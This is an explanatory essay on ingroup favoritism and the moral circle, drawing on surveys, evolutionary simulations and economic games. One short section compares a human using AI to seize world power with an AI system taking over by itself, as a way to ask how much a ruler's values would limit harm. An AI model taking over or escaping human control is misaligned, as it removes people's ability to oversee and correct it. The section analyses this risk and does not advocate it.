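# Ingroup Favoritism and the Breadth of Moral Concern

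## What ingroup favoritism and the moral circle are

Ingroup favoritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own groups better than other people. The group may be a family, a village, a religion, an ethnic group or a nation. The people someone counts as members are the ingroup, and everyone else is the outgroup. The moral circle, a related idea from philosophy, is the set of beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally, whether or not the person has any tie to them. Researchers mostly study favoritism by observing how people share money or cooperate, and the moral circle by asking people who or what deserves their concern.

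### Dividing $1,000

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports interviews with about 64,000 people in 60 countries, conducted between September 2020 and February 2021. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, converted into local currency and scaled to national income, and had to divide it between two people with the same standard of living. The two were a random stranger from the respondent's own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world. Respondents could keep nothing, so selfishness could not affect the answer. The paper defines universalism as giving equal weight to a stranger and an ingroup member, and scores it as the percentage given to the more distant person, so 50 is an even split.

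A respondent who gives $700 to the compatriot and $300 to the foreigner shows ingroup favoritism. We can safely infer little else from the answer, because the respondent may still wish the foreigner well.

Outgroup hostility is a willingness to harm outsiders or see them worse off, as distinct from helping them less. The $1,000 question can't measure it, because every dollar withheld from the foreigner goes to a compatriot. To detect hostility, an experimenter has to offer harm as a separate option, preferably one that players must pay for. Ross and Pisor, in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, did this in two rural communities in Colombia. Players looked at photographs of the other adults in their community. In one game, they could place coins on any of the photographs as gifts. In another, they could give up 1,000 pesos for a token that cut a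 chosen neighbor's payout by 4,000.

A respondent who gives the foreigner nothing may still care about the foreigner's welfare. An altruism weight measures how much another person's welfare counts in someone's decisions, relative to the welfare of other people. Suppose the compatriot's weight is 1 and the foreigner's is *w*. If the respondent thinks that every dollar does as much good as the last, the best split gives the compatriot everything whenever *w* is below 1, so weights of 0.9 and 0 lead to the same answer. If the respondent thinks that money does less good the more of it someone receives, the best split depends on *w*. Economists often model this by letting the good done grow with the logarithm of the sum, which makes the foreigner's share *w*/(1 + *w*). Out of $1,000, the foreigner then gets $333 at a weight of 0.5, $91 at a weight of 0.1, and nothing only at a weight of zero.

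A better way to tell a small weight from none is to see whether someone will help a foreigner when helping requires almost no sacrifice. Someone who weights a foreigner's benefit at 0.01 of a compatriot's will take a dollar's worth of benefit from a compatriot if a foreigner gains more than a hundred dollars' worth. Someone with a weight of zero will not do this for any gain, and will not make even a tiny sacrifice to help a foreigner. Two people can differ in this way and still give the same answer to the survey.

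Writers on evolution often use a single term, parochial altruism, for the combination of helping insiders and harming outsiders. Pisor and Ross (2023), in *Parochial altruism*, define it as ingroup favoritism paired with outgroup hostility, and report that the pairing varies widely across individuals, situations and groups. Other authors use the term for favoritism alone. Ross and Pisor trace part of the confusion to the economist Samuel Bowles and his colleagues, who defined altruism as benefiting others at a cost to oneself and parochialism as favoring insiders. Neither definition mentions harm. Hostility entered the term through their mathematical models, which predicted that altruism toward insiders and hostility toward outsiders would each help the other spread. National parochialism, a term from research on cooperation, is narrower. It means cooperating more with compatriots than with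 foreigners or people of unknown nationality, and does not imply a wish to hurt anyone.

### Sumner and the link between loyalty and hatred

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Folkways*, a 1906 study of custom by the Yale professor William Graham Sumner. Sumner pictured early society as small groups scattered over a territory. Each "in-group" had peace, law and industry among its members, and its relation to "out-groups" was war and plunder, except where agreements had modified it. Sumner used "ethnocentrism" for the view that one's own group is the center of everything and the standard for rating all the others. (The sociologist Ludwig Gumplowicz had used the word in print by 1879, but Sumner made it famous.) Sumner reported that Greenlanders thought Europeans had come to Greenland to learn virtue and good manners from them, and that several peoples called themselves by a word that meant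 "men." He saw the same outlook in the great powers, where writers in Russia, France, Germany and the United States all took their own country's civilizing mission for granted.

Sumner also claimed that the needs of war with outsiders produce peace inside the group, so loyalty to it and hatred of outsiders "all grow together, common products of the same situation." If he is right, there is little point in separating favoritism from hostility, because a group with much of one will have much of the other.

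The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954, arguing that attachment to the ingroup comes first and can go with almost any attitude to outsiders, from mild liking through indifference to hatred. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, gathered the evidence for Allport's view. The most direct test came from Brewer's earlier work with Donald Campbell on 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Nearly all the groups rated themselves above every other group on traits such as honesty, friendliness and trustworthiness. But the correlation between how highly a group thought of itself and how much social distance it kept from the others was essentially zero. With only 30 groups, that result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.36 in either direction, but it is still hard to reconcile with the tight link that Sumner described. Brewer also reports that, in laboratory studies,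 people who favor their own group when they hand out rewards mostly stop doing so when they hand out burdens or penalties.

The link does appear under threat. In a 1998 study that Brewer cites, Duckitt and Mphuthing found that Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, the dominant group with which they saw themselves in conflict. Their identification did not correlate with their attitudes toward English-speaking Whites or Whites in general. Brewer also sees potential harm in favoritism. A group that takes its own customs for the moral law may come to despise people who live differently. Contempt usually leads to avoidance, and groups have lived beside each other in mutual contempt for long periods without war. But the prospect of close contact can turn contempt into expulsion or worse.

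### What "universal" can mean

Sumner took ethnocentrism to be a general human condition. The anthropologist Donald Brown gave that idea its best-known modern form in *Human Universals* (1991). He wrote the book to counter what Brown (2017), in *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, recalls as a professional habit of denying or playing down anything that all peoples have in common. One chapter presents the common features as an ethnography of an imaginary "Universal People." A later version of the list, Brown's *Human Universals* (2002), which Steven Pinker printed in *The Blank Slate*, includes ethnocentrism, biases in favor of the ingroup, a preference for one's own children and close kin, and the "limited effective range" of moral sentiments. It also includes empathy, hospitality and a concept of fairness.

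The meaning of such an entry depends on the sense of "universal." Moynihan (2016), in *LSC Family and Diversity Issues Supplement*, reprints a classification of universals by the anthropologist Melvin Konner. Some universals, such as walking on two legs, belong to every normal person. Others hold on average in every population but not for every individual; Konner's example is that males are more physically aggressive than females. Still others are features of cultures, such as rules against incest, and Konner's list of these includes "ethical dualism," meaning different rules for the ingroup and the outgroup.

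To show that everyone favors their ingroup, researchers would have to test individuals in many societies and find almost no exceptions. The existing evidence is against this, at least where money is concerned, because about 26 percent of respondents in the 60-country survey divided the money equally every time. Some of them may have given the answer they thought would sound decent to an interviewer. Each respondent also faced only three of the six possible pairings, so some who always split evenly may never have had to choose between a relative and a stranger. Even so, a quarter of the sample is a large share for these two limitations to explain.

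Testing the claim about averages requires representative samples from each society, and the claim would be false if any society, on average, showed no favoritism or favored the outgroup. The same survey supports the claim, since the average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26 percent in the least universalist countries to 46 percent in the most universalist, below 50 percent in every country. But an average can be a weak guide to individuals. Researchers often report a gap between two groups or conditions as an effect size *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, and two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 92 percent.

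The usual evidence that favoritism exists in nearly every society is the ethnographic record. An anthropologist reads accounts of many unrelated peoples and counts the exceptions. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, Brown (2004) calls a trait a near universal if it has a few known or likely exceptions, as keeping dogs does, and puts ethnocentrism in the stricter class of traits found among all peoples on record. Brown acknowledges that most of the sampling behind such claims has not been rigorous, and that the original reports come from different observers, sometimes writing long intervals apart. Finding a trait everywhere also doesn't prove it is innate, since useful inventions such as cooking probably spread with the earliest humans. Brown regards ethnocentrism as a complex of traits rather than a single one, so a people with plenty of pride could count as a case whether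 or not they were particularly hostile. Classifying ethnocentrism as universal therefore doesn't establish how strong the favoritism is, how many members of a society share it, or whether they wish anyone harm.

### The moral circle

The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image of the moral circle in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), but Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, trace it to the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky. Lecky wrote in 1869 that benevolent feeling at first includes only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Singer argued that altruism evolved to serve kin and tribe, and that people then extended it by reasoning, because someone who asks what justifies concern for a neighbor will find that the answer also applies to strangers and to any animal that can suffer.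 Whether the circle has widened is a historical question, separate from whether it should.

Graham and colleagues draw the moral circle as a set of rings, with the self in the middle, then family, community, nation, all humans, all mammals, all living things and all things. They describe one force that pulls the circle inward, toward kin and tribe, and another that pushes it outward, against any boundary. They think that each force has both instincts and arguments behind it, and that the two conflict within the same person, whereas Singer treats the inward pull as instinct and the outward push as reason.

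Where the moral circle's edge lies and how quickly concern fades toward that edge can vary separately. Beings in an outer ring have a small weight, and those beyond the edge have a weight of zero. Somebody may have a very wide circle and still care a hundred times more about the people near its center. Psychologists use the term moral expansiveness to cover both how many kinds of beings a person places in the circle and how near the center the person places them. They measure it with a questionnaire called the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Philosophers use the term speciesism for giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, whether that means a little less weight or none.

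### Whether partiality is a fault

Many people would think less of a parent who split $1,000 evenly between a daughter and a stranger. Philosophers who agree speak of special duties, which people owe to family, friends or compatriots because of their relationship and do not owe to everyone. Edmund Burke argued in 1790 that attachment to the "little platoon" we belong to is the first step toward love of country and then of mankind. Graham and colleagues report more practical arguments, that care for people nearby is easier to keep up and that aid to distant countries is inefficient at best and harmful at worst. Theresa May, then British prime minister, made a political version of the case in 2016 when she said that people who believe they are citizens of the world are citizens of nowhere.

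Impartialists hold that a given interest counts the same whoever has it. Burke's contemporary Richard Price thought the preference for one's own family and friends was a delusion, and patriotism a noble passion that needed direction. An impartialist can still approve of many kinds of partiality. Parents usually know what their own children need, so children in general may do best if parents look after their own. Impartialists and believers in special duties disagree when this arrangement works badly, for instance when $100 would do far more for a child abroad than for one's own. The impartialist sees the family tie as a means to everyone's good, which it no longer serves in this case, while a believer in special duties thinks the tie is itself a reason to favor one's own child, even here.

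Special duties are what a person owes to insiders beyond what everyone is owed, so outsiders are still owed something. A father may feed his own child first, but he may not take the neighbor's food to do it.

### Why rulers come in

Favoritism is one of the values humans share, and Brown's list includes ethnocentrism along with empathy and fairness. This casts doubt on a hope held by some people who worry about concentrated power, that any human who seized it would share the core human values and that this would limit how bad the future could be. Tom Davidson gives a version of this argument in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which compares a person who uses artificial intelligence to take over the world with an AI system that takes over by itself. Davidson writes that most humans like happiness, love, games and friendship, so human values may not vary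 all that much. Davidson still leans toward thinking the human takeover would be worse, but a commenter on the original posting recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and judged the human takeover probably better. A ruler with ordinary values might give most of humanity a small weight, or no weight, or might wish some of it harm, and how bad the future could be would depend on which of these was true.

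## Evolutionary models of why people favor their own group

Whether people who favor insiders also wish outsiders harm may depend on how favoritism evolved. Sumner was probably right to link the two if favoritism evolved together with hostility because the combination helps groups win wars. But if it evolved because it keeps cooperation going within a group, people could favor insiders without any ill will toward outsiders. Researchers have modeled both possibilities. In either case, they have to explain how helping could evolve, because someone who gives something up to help others ends up with less than a neighbor who takes the help and gives nothing. Over many generations, natural selection should eliminate the helpers.

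### War between groups

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, argue that war can keep altruists from dying out. In their model, one gene determines whether a person is altruistic, and a second determines whether they are parochial or tolerant. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, not just partial to their own. Of the four resulting types, only parochial altruists fight, because parochial people who are not altruists won't risk death for the group, and tolerant people are not hostile to other groups.

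Altruism and parochialism are each a disadvantage on their own. An altruist contributes 0.01 units per generation to a common pool, which produces 0.02 units of benefit. All 26 members of the group share that benefit equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, up to 0.026 in all, while parochial people gain nothing. In peacetime, therefore, tolerant people who contribute nothing leave the most children.

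Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) describes a simulation of 20 groups in which everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist. Each generation, every group meets another. The chance that a meeting turns hostile is 1 minus the product of the shares of tolerant members in the two groups, so a meeting between groups that are 90 and 80 percent tolerant still turns hostile 28 percent of the time. Hostile groups then go to war with a probability equal to the difference between their shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting.

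Suppose the shares are 60 and 40 percent. The groups go to war 20 percent of the time. The stronger side wins 60 percent of those wars, and the rest are draws. In every war, each fighter on either side has a 14 percent chance of dying. After a defeat, each survivor on the losing side has a 50 percent chance of dying (2.5 times the 20-point gap between the shares), and the winners' children fill the empty places. Members of each group then play the common-pot game and have children in proportion to their earnings. Finally, a quarter of each group moves to other groups at random. A mutation rate of 0.5 percent keeps all four types in the population.

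Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time near one of two states. In one, about 15 percent of people are altruists, about 15 percent are parochial, and most meetings between groups are peaceful. In the other, both shares are near 85 percent, and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. A switch from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

In the warlike state, any one parochial altruist would have more children by changing type, even allowing for the greater risk that the group would lose a war. The type spreads because wars mostly occur between groups with unequal numbers of parochial altruists, and groups with many replace groups with few. A fighter's sacrifice benefits the fighter's groupmates, most of whom are also fighters. The type needs both altruism and hostility to spread this way, since hostility causes the wars and only altruists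 are willing to fight in them.

The model therefore predicts societies with both traits or neither. The evidence for this is weak. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* reports mixed findings on whether the two occur together. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, cite a sample of 186 small-scale societies in which hostility toward other ethnic groups did not correlate with attachment to one's own. Attachment is not quite the same as costly help, but Brewer and Campbell got the same result in East Africa.

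Researchers also disagree about whether prehistoric people fought enough for the model to work. In its warlike state, war kills 3.6 percent of the population each generation. Choi and Bowles thought this rate was easily realistic, since the estimate they used for early humans was more than three times as high. But the anthropologist Paul Roscoe, commenting on the report *Violence Before Agriculture*, calls the data on war deaths "exceptionally fragile." *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* gives some reasons: researchers define war differently, outside governments may have suppressed fighting before ethnographers could record it, and the archaeological sites that survive may not be typical.

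Hugo Meijer's *The Origins of War* (2024) describes two views of how war began. On the "deep roots" view, humans inherited war from the ancestor they shared with chimpanzees about seven million years ago. On the "shallow roots" view, peace between groups came first, and war began only with settled life and farming. Meijer reviewed archaeological evidence from around the world and, according to Lancaster University's summary, found neither constant war nor unbroken peace. Glowacki's *The controversial origins of war and peace* likewise concludes that small-scale war is older than farming and that cooperation between groups is also part of the human inheritance.

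An intermediate answer is still compatible with the model, because the true death rate could be a third of the estimate that Choi and Bowles used and still be about high enough. A more serious problem may be the assumption that people move to other groups at random. *Warfare and Migration in Human Prehistory* argues that distance and kinship shaped both where people moved and whom they fought. Groups that exchange members become more alike, and a war between similar groups barely changes the mix of types. If foragers mostly fought the neighbors they also married, 3.6 percent might not be enough. Choi and Bowles's experiments support this concern, since parochial altruists became rarer when groups were larger or more people migrated, both of which made the groups more alike.

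### Visible tags on a grid

*The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, describes a simulation in which favoritism evolves without war. Agents live on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent has one of four visible tags, which we can picture as colors, and two inherited rules: whether to help neighbors of its own color, and whether to help neighbors of other colors. The rules combine into four strategies: humanitarians help everyone, ethnocentrics help only their own color, traitors help only other colors, and selfish agents help nobody.

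A round begins when a new agent with random traits lands in an empty cell. Every agent then gets a 12 percent chance of reproducing and meets its neighbors, up to four. Helping a neighbor lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbor's by 3. Next, the agents try to reproduce in random order. A successful agent places a copy of itself in an empty cell next door, and each of the copy's traits has a 0.5 percent chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10 percent chance of dying.

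A red agent might have four neighbors: two red ethnocentrics, a blue ethnocentric and a blue humanitarian. If the agent is ethnocentric, it loses 2 points by helping the two reds. It gains 9 points from the help of the two reds and the blue humanitarian, and finishes with a 19 percent chance of reproducing. The table shows the same calculation for the other strategies, and for an agent whose four neighbors are copies of itself. The last column shows how common each strategy was at the end of Hammond and Axelrod's runs of 2,000 rounds.

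| Strategy of the red agent | Chance of reproducing, mixed neighbors | Chance of reproducing, four copies of itself | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | 19% | 20% | 75% |
| Humanitarian | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Selfish | 21% | 12% | 8% |
| Traitorous | 19% | 12% | 2% |

A selfish agent does best among mixed neighbors, but only briefly, because its offspring occupy neighboring cells and are selfish too. It is soon surrounded by agents that don't help it, and its chance of reproducing is barely above its chance of dying. Humanitarians and ethnocentrics do equally well among their own kind, and humanitarians compete strongly while the grid is filling up. After about 300 rounds, the grid is full and clusters of different colors meet. Along those borders, ethnocentrics receive help from humanitarians and give none back. Without ethnocentrics in the simulation, humanitarians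 take over.

Agents in this model can withhold help from outsiders but cannot harm them, so the model does not represent hostility, although some later authors describe its ethnocentric agents as hostile. The model also cannot distinguish a small altruism weight from none, because the amount a helper loses and the amount a recipient gains never change.

The result holds when modelers halve or double settings such as the size of the grid or how much an agent gives up by helping, but it is much more sensitive to movement. In *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) let agents remember how others had treated them and gave each agent some chance of moving to a random empty cell every round. Some agents judged a neighbor by their last dealings with anyone in that neighbor's group, while others judged the neighbor as an individual. With no movement, agents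 that judged by group made up 75 percent of the population, and most were ethnocentric. Once the chance of moving exceeded 2 percent per round, about 80 percent of agents judged individuals, and most of these treated each neighbor as that neighbor had last treated them. Movement breaks up the single-color clusters, so agents meet more outsiders and a neighbor's color is less useful for predicting its behavior. But cooperation of every kind collapsed when more than about 10 percent of agents moved each round.

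De and colleagues also compared the 50 US states. In states where more residents had been born elsewhere, fewer people agreed that Americans should always buy American products (a correlation of −0.65). That fits the simulation, but people who move between states may differ in many other ways from those who stay, and a preference for domestic goods is a poor measure of hostility.

Other critics doubt that the model explains much. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from the simulation and got more cooperation, which undercuts the idea that favoritism makes cooperation possible. Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model does little to advance understanding of the subject. The results also depend on the game the agents play. Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites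 promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, used one in which helping someone who gives nothing back is still better than both sides refusing to help, as when two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Agents that helped everyone came to dominate when helping required little sacrifice, there were many tags, and uninhabitable cells were scattered across the grid.

### Reputation inside the group

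In *The group heuristic*, the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi explains ingroup favoritism without assuming war or a spatial grid. He starts from generalized exchange, in which people who give help get it back from someone other than the person they helped. Examples include friends who take turns giving parties and members of a rotating credit association, who all pay into a pot that a different member takes each time. The arrangement fails if people can take without giving, so it depends on members having a reputation to lose.

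In a theory called bounded generalized reciprocity, Yamagishi proposed that people follow a rule of thumb, the group heuristic, which leads them to expect mutual help within any group they belong to. They help fellow members because they expect the group to look after them in return, and because a bad reputation could get them excluded. Outsiders are not part of this exchange, so helping them brings no return and refusing them brings no penalty. Once most members behave this way, each does best to go along, at least where other groups are closed to newcomers. According to Imagawa and colleagues' (2026) summary of the theory, favoritism is a by-product of strong cooperation within groups and involves no wish to treat outsiders badly.

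The theory predicts that favoritism will disappear when nobody in the group can learn of it. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* describes a test by Yamagishi and Mifune, in which one player divided money with another who had no say. Dividers favored their own group when both players knew each other's group, but not when the recipient didn't know the divider's group. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* presents a mathematical version of the theory, in which favoritism arises when people share information about reputations within their groups. Everyone in the model would earn more if they all helped regardless of group.

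Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, classify this as a theory about beliefs, meaning what people expect others to do. Its main rival, social identity theory, is about preferences. It holds that people come to see the group as part of themselves and want it to compare well with others. The two theories have very different implications for a ruler with absolute power. Because nobody can exclude such a ruler, he has no reputational reason to favor insiders, or to help anyone, but he could still have a preference for his own people.

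Yamagishi's theory works best if people's reputations don't extend beyond their group, but they often do. A trader who plans to return to a neighboring village needs a good name there. Choi and Bowles list benefits early humans could get from friendly neighbors, including help in bad years, long-distance exchange, and the use of land that hostile groups would leave empty as a buffer. Marriage between groups is another reason to stay on good terms. *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (2015) reports simulations in which agents can cooperate to mate across group lines, which gives an advantage to agents that help everyone. Where ties between groups are valuable, selection could favor people who keep a good reputation in several groups. They might still favor their own group, but they would have reason to treat many outsiders well.

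### Why populations might differ

If these models are right, favoritism should be stronger where war is common, where people rarely move, or where losing one's place in the group is ruinous. Hruschka and Henrich collect more specific hypotheses about why favoritism varies between populations.

The hypothesis closest to Yamagishi's theory is that where governments protect people and provide a safety net, a wide network of relatives and friends matters less as insurance, and dealing with strangers is safer. Another, which goes back to Max Weber, is that Protestantism loosened the hold of the extended family, and people who relied less on their relatives had less reason to favor them. A third is that people who trade often with strangers learn norms of treating them fairly, and that markets in turn spread more easily where such norms already exist. Some researchers credit world religions, such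 as Christianity and Islam, with teaching similar norms, although taking part in religious rituals seems to increase favoritism. Mass media and contact with foreigners might also lead people to think of humanity as a single group.

Other hypotheses attribute ingroup favoritism to particular dangers. According to the pathogen hypothesis, outsiders may bring infection, so people in places with more disease keep to their own group. Extreme heat or cold might have a similar effect on populations too poor to protect themselves from it. War might also strengthen people's ties to their own group. One study in Georgia and Sierra Leone found this effect mainly in people who experienced war between about 7 and 20 years of age. They became more egalitarian toward insiders but did not change how they treated outsiders.

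These hypotheses are hard to separate because disease, poverty, war and weak government tend to occur in the same places. Hruschka and Henrich cite the example of U.S. states, where those with more infectious disease had seemed more collectivist, meaning more devoted to the ingroup. When researchers split the data by race, the pattern came entirely from differences between Black and white Americans. In Hruschka and Henrich's own comparison across countries, insecurity and poor institutions explained favoritism better than pathogens did.

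The hypotheses also differ in how fast people could change. Gene frequencies take many generations to shift, while a child can learn a norm in a few years and a frightened adult can come to favor their own group more within minutes. One proposal linked collectivism to a gene variant associated with anxiety, but a later analysis found that migration and random change could explain the pattern.

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a trait. War, tags and reputation each produce favoritism in simulations, so observing favoritism in people does little to show which of them, if any, was responsible. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They add that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism, so it need not be fixed even if it evolved as they describe.

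The Iban of Borneo, whom Hruschka and Henrich discuss, changed how they treated other groups in about 200 years, or eight generations, much faster than anyone changed in Choi and Bowles's simulation. In the 19th century, the Iban took the heads of people from other groups, believing this could cure the sick and bring good harvests, but regarded killing a member of their own group as a crime comparable to incest. Colonial and state governments banned headhunting by force. Today many Iban also think of themselves as Malaysians and work alongside people whose ancestors fought theirs, though violence still breaks out at times.

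## Experiments on cooperation with insiders and strangers

Generations of raiding shaped how the Iban treated outsiders. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how people would treat another group if they had no such history, no quarrel with it and nothing to gain by hurting it. He and his colleagues tested this on schoolboys in Bristol around 1970, and researchers have since run hundreds of games on a similar principle. Players decide how much money to give someone, knowing little about the person except which group they belong to, so an experimenter can change the group and see whether the amount changes.

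### Groups with no history

*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) describes experiments that put boys of 14 and 15 into groups that meant almost nothing. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. The boys either guessed how many dots were on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy in private that he was, say, an overestimator or a member of the Klee group. He thought the label reflected his answers, but they had assigned it at random. Nobody learned which of the others shared his label. According to Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, the boys came from the same school and already knew each other, so they might have favored their friends if they had known who was in their group.

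Each boy then divided money between two others, never himself, knowing only which groups they belonged to. He chose one pair of sums from a row called a payoff matrix. Suppose the row starts at 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, and each step adds 1 point for the insider and 2 for the outsider, up to 19 and 25. A boy who wants to be fair picks 13 and 13. A boy who cares only about how much the insider gets picks 19 and 25. A boy has a reason to pick 7 and 1 only if he wants his own group to come out ahead, because that choice gives the insider a 6-point lead but 12 points fewer than he could have had.

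Researchers combine choices from several matrices into "pull" scores. As Ramsey explains in *Group bias and discrimination*, each score compares a discriminatory strategy with a more generous one, such as maximizing the ingroup's lead with maximizing the total for everyone. Tajfel's boys in Bristol consistently favored their own group, even when this reduced the total. Tajfel and Turner (1979) contrasted this with Muzafer Sherif's studies at boys' summer camps, where the organizers set up contests that only one side could win. Such open conflict is often enough to produce discrimination, but Tajfel's boys discriminated without it.

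The effect is easy to strengthen or weaken. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments since 1970 and found the strongest evidence for the influence of norms. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues' summary of the review, people discriminated more after experimenters reminded them of loyalty or competition, and less after reminders of equality. They also discriminated more when they seemed to have chosen their group or to share its fate. The review found conflicting results on whether people stop favoring their group when they hand out penalties instead of rewards, so Brewer's report that they mostly do may be too strong. Most participants were white, middle-class university students.

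More recent experiments suggest that people may discriminate even without groups. In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people in the United Kingdom, Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey left out groups. Participants chose a painting, estimated the number of dots or tossed a coin, then gave money to one other person whose result they could see. According to the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), they gave on average 43.1 percent more to someone whose result matched their own, and they discriminated even after a coin toss. Some of the favoritism that researchers had attributed to group identity may therefore come from liking anyone who seems similar. Group identity could still be an additional cause, and participants may have thought of "people who got heads" as a sort of group without prompting.

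### What players expect in return

The boys in Tajfel's experiments received money from one another as well as giving it, so Yamagishi's theory can explain the result. On this theory, each boy favored his own group because he expected its members to favor him. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, argues instead that any bias in these experiments must come from membership alone, since by definition the setting gives people nothing else to learn from. But the experimenters could only remove information about these particular groups. The boys still had about 14 years' experience of families, teams and school houses, where members usually help each other.

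Different games help separate the two explanations. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept it, so the divider has nothing to expect from the recipient. In a social dilemma, each player does best by keeping their own money, but everyone does better if everyone gives, so a player who wants to cooperate has to think about what the others will do. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of 212 experiments covering both types of game. Overall, people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, with an effect size of *d* = 0.32. The effect size was 0.19 in dictator games and others without mutual dependence, and 0.42 in social dilemmas.

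Favoritism should have vanished in dictator games if it depended only on expected return, and been about as strong there as in social dilemmas if it depended only on caring more about insiders. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that both explanations are partly right, and that expectations may account for more than half of the favoritism in social dilemmas. Balliet and colleagues also found more favoritism when both players knew each other's group than when only one did, as Yamagishi's theory predicts. Even the 0.19 in dictator games may partly reflect a habit of treating insiders as people who will repay a favor. Everett and colleagues, reviewing the same kinds of games a year later, still thought it unclear how much favoritism reflected concern for insiders and how much reflected beliefs about them.

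Players can also learn what to expect from a partner. A newer meta-analysis, *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, covers experiments in which people invest with the same partner repeatedly. Its comparison of insiders and outsiders draws on 21 experiments, which grouped people by race, nationality, politics or some other division. People invested more with partners who returned more, and on average this response did not depend on the partner's group, though results varied widely between studies.

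Some groups produce no favoritism. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* reports a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person version of a social dilemma, between people who belonged to different centers of a mentoring program. Sixty-eight percent made the same choice whichever center their partner came from, 16 percent cooperated more with their own center, and 16 percent cooperated more with the other. A label that an experimenter has just invented can evidently matter more than membership of a real organization, perhaps partly because the label is often the only thing a player knows about the partner.

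### Differences between cultures

Fischer and Derham (2016), in *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, collected 269 samples from 18 societies, with 21,266 participants. The average bias was 0.369 on a scale based on correlations, which converts to a *d* of about 0.75. This is much larger than the figure for cooperation, probably because the data include ratings of how good each group is, and people can praise their own group without giving anything up. The country averages were all positive, from 0.22 in Sweden to 0.99 in Portugal, although each of those two rests on only two samples. The average was twice as high in the United States (0.46, from 74 samples) as in Britain (0.23, from 80 samples), even though the two countries share a language and much of their culture.

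Differences between societies accounted for only 8.75 percent of the variability in ingroup bias. Fischer and Derham found more bias in societies that score high on uncertainty avoidance, a measure of how far people rely on formal rules to avoid ambiguous situations. This measure explained 79 percent of the differences between societies that remained after they had allowed for the groups' status and for whether the groups were real or artificial, which is roughly 2 percent of all the variability in the data. Bias toward real groups, as opposed to artificial ones, was stronger in societies that place less value on personal autonomy. Fischer and Derham could not separate favoring insiders from disparaging outsiders, because too few of the original studies had measured both.

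Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, gave 1,850 people the same task, which avoids comparing ratings from one country with coin games from another. Participants joined artificial groups and repeatedly chose between a selfish option and one that cost them a little money but benefited someone else. Based on the study's statistical model, a typical participant chose the generous option about 22 percent of the time for an outsider and 57 percent for an insider. This gap is far larger than in most experiments. One likely reason is that participants had first competed for a bonus against a member of the other group, a step the researchers added to make the groups matter more.

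Favoritism appeared in every country. It was stronger where government was less effective, as some of the hypotheses in Hruschka and Henrich's collection predict, but also in more individualistic and more religious countries, which surprised the researchers. It was also stronger where Covid-19 had killed more people, but weaker where the historical burden of disease was heavier. Twenty countries are too few to separate the effects of five national characteristics confidently. A larger planned study, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, aims to recruit more than 200 people in each of over 50 nations and compare bias toward an artificial group with bias toward a first cousin and a compatriot.

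### Compatriots and foreigners in 42 nations

Nationality matters much more to people than a preference for Klee's paintings. The largest experiment on favoritism toward compatriots is by Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*. In December 2018, they tested 18,411 people from nations that together have about 73 percent of the world's population. *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* analyzes an earlier trust experiment on the same subject, with 3,236 people in 17 countries.

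Participants played a prisoner's dilemma online. Each player started with 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average wage in the player's country, and decided how many to give to a partner. The experimenters doubled whatever a player gave. If both players gave everything, each finished with 20 units, and if both gave nothing, each kept 10. A player who kept everything while the partner gave everything finished with 30 and left the partner with none. A player therefore earned more by keeping the units, whatever the partner did.

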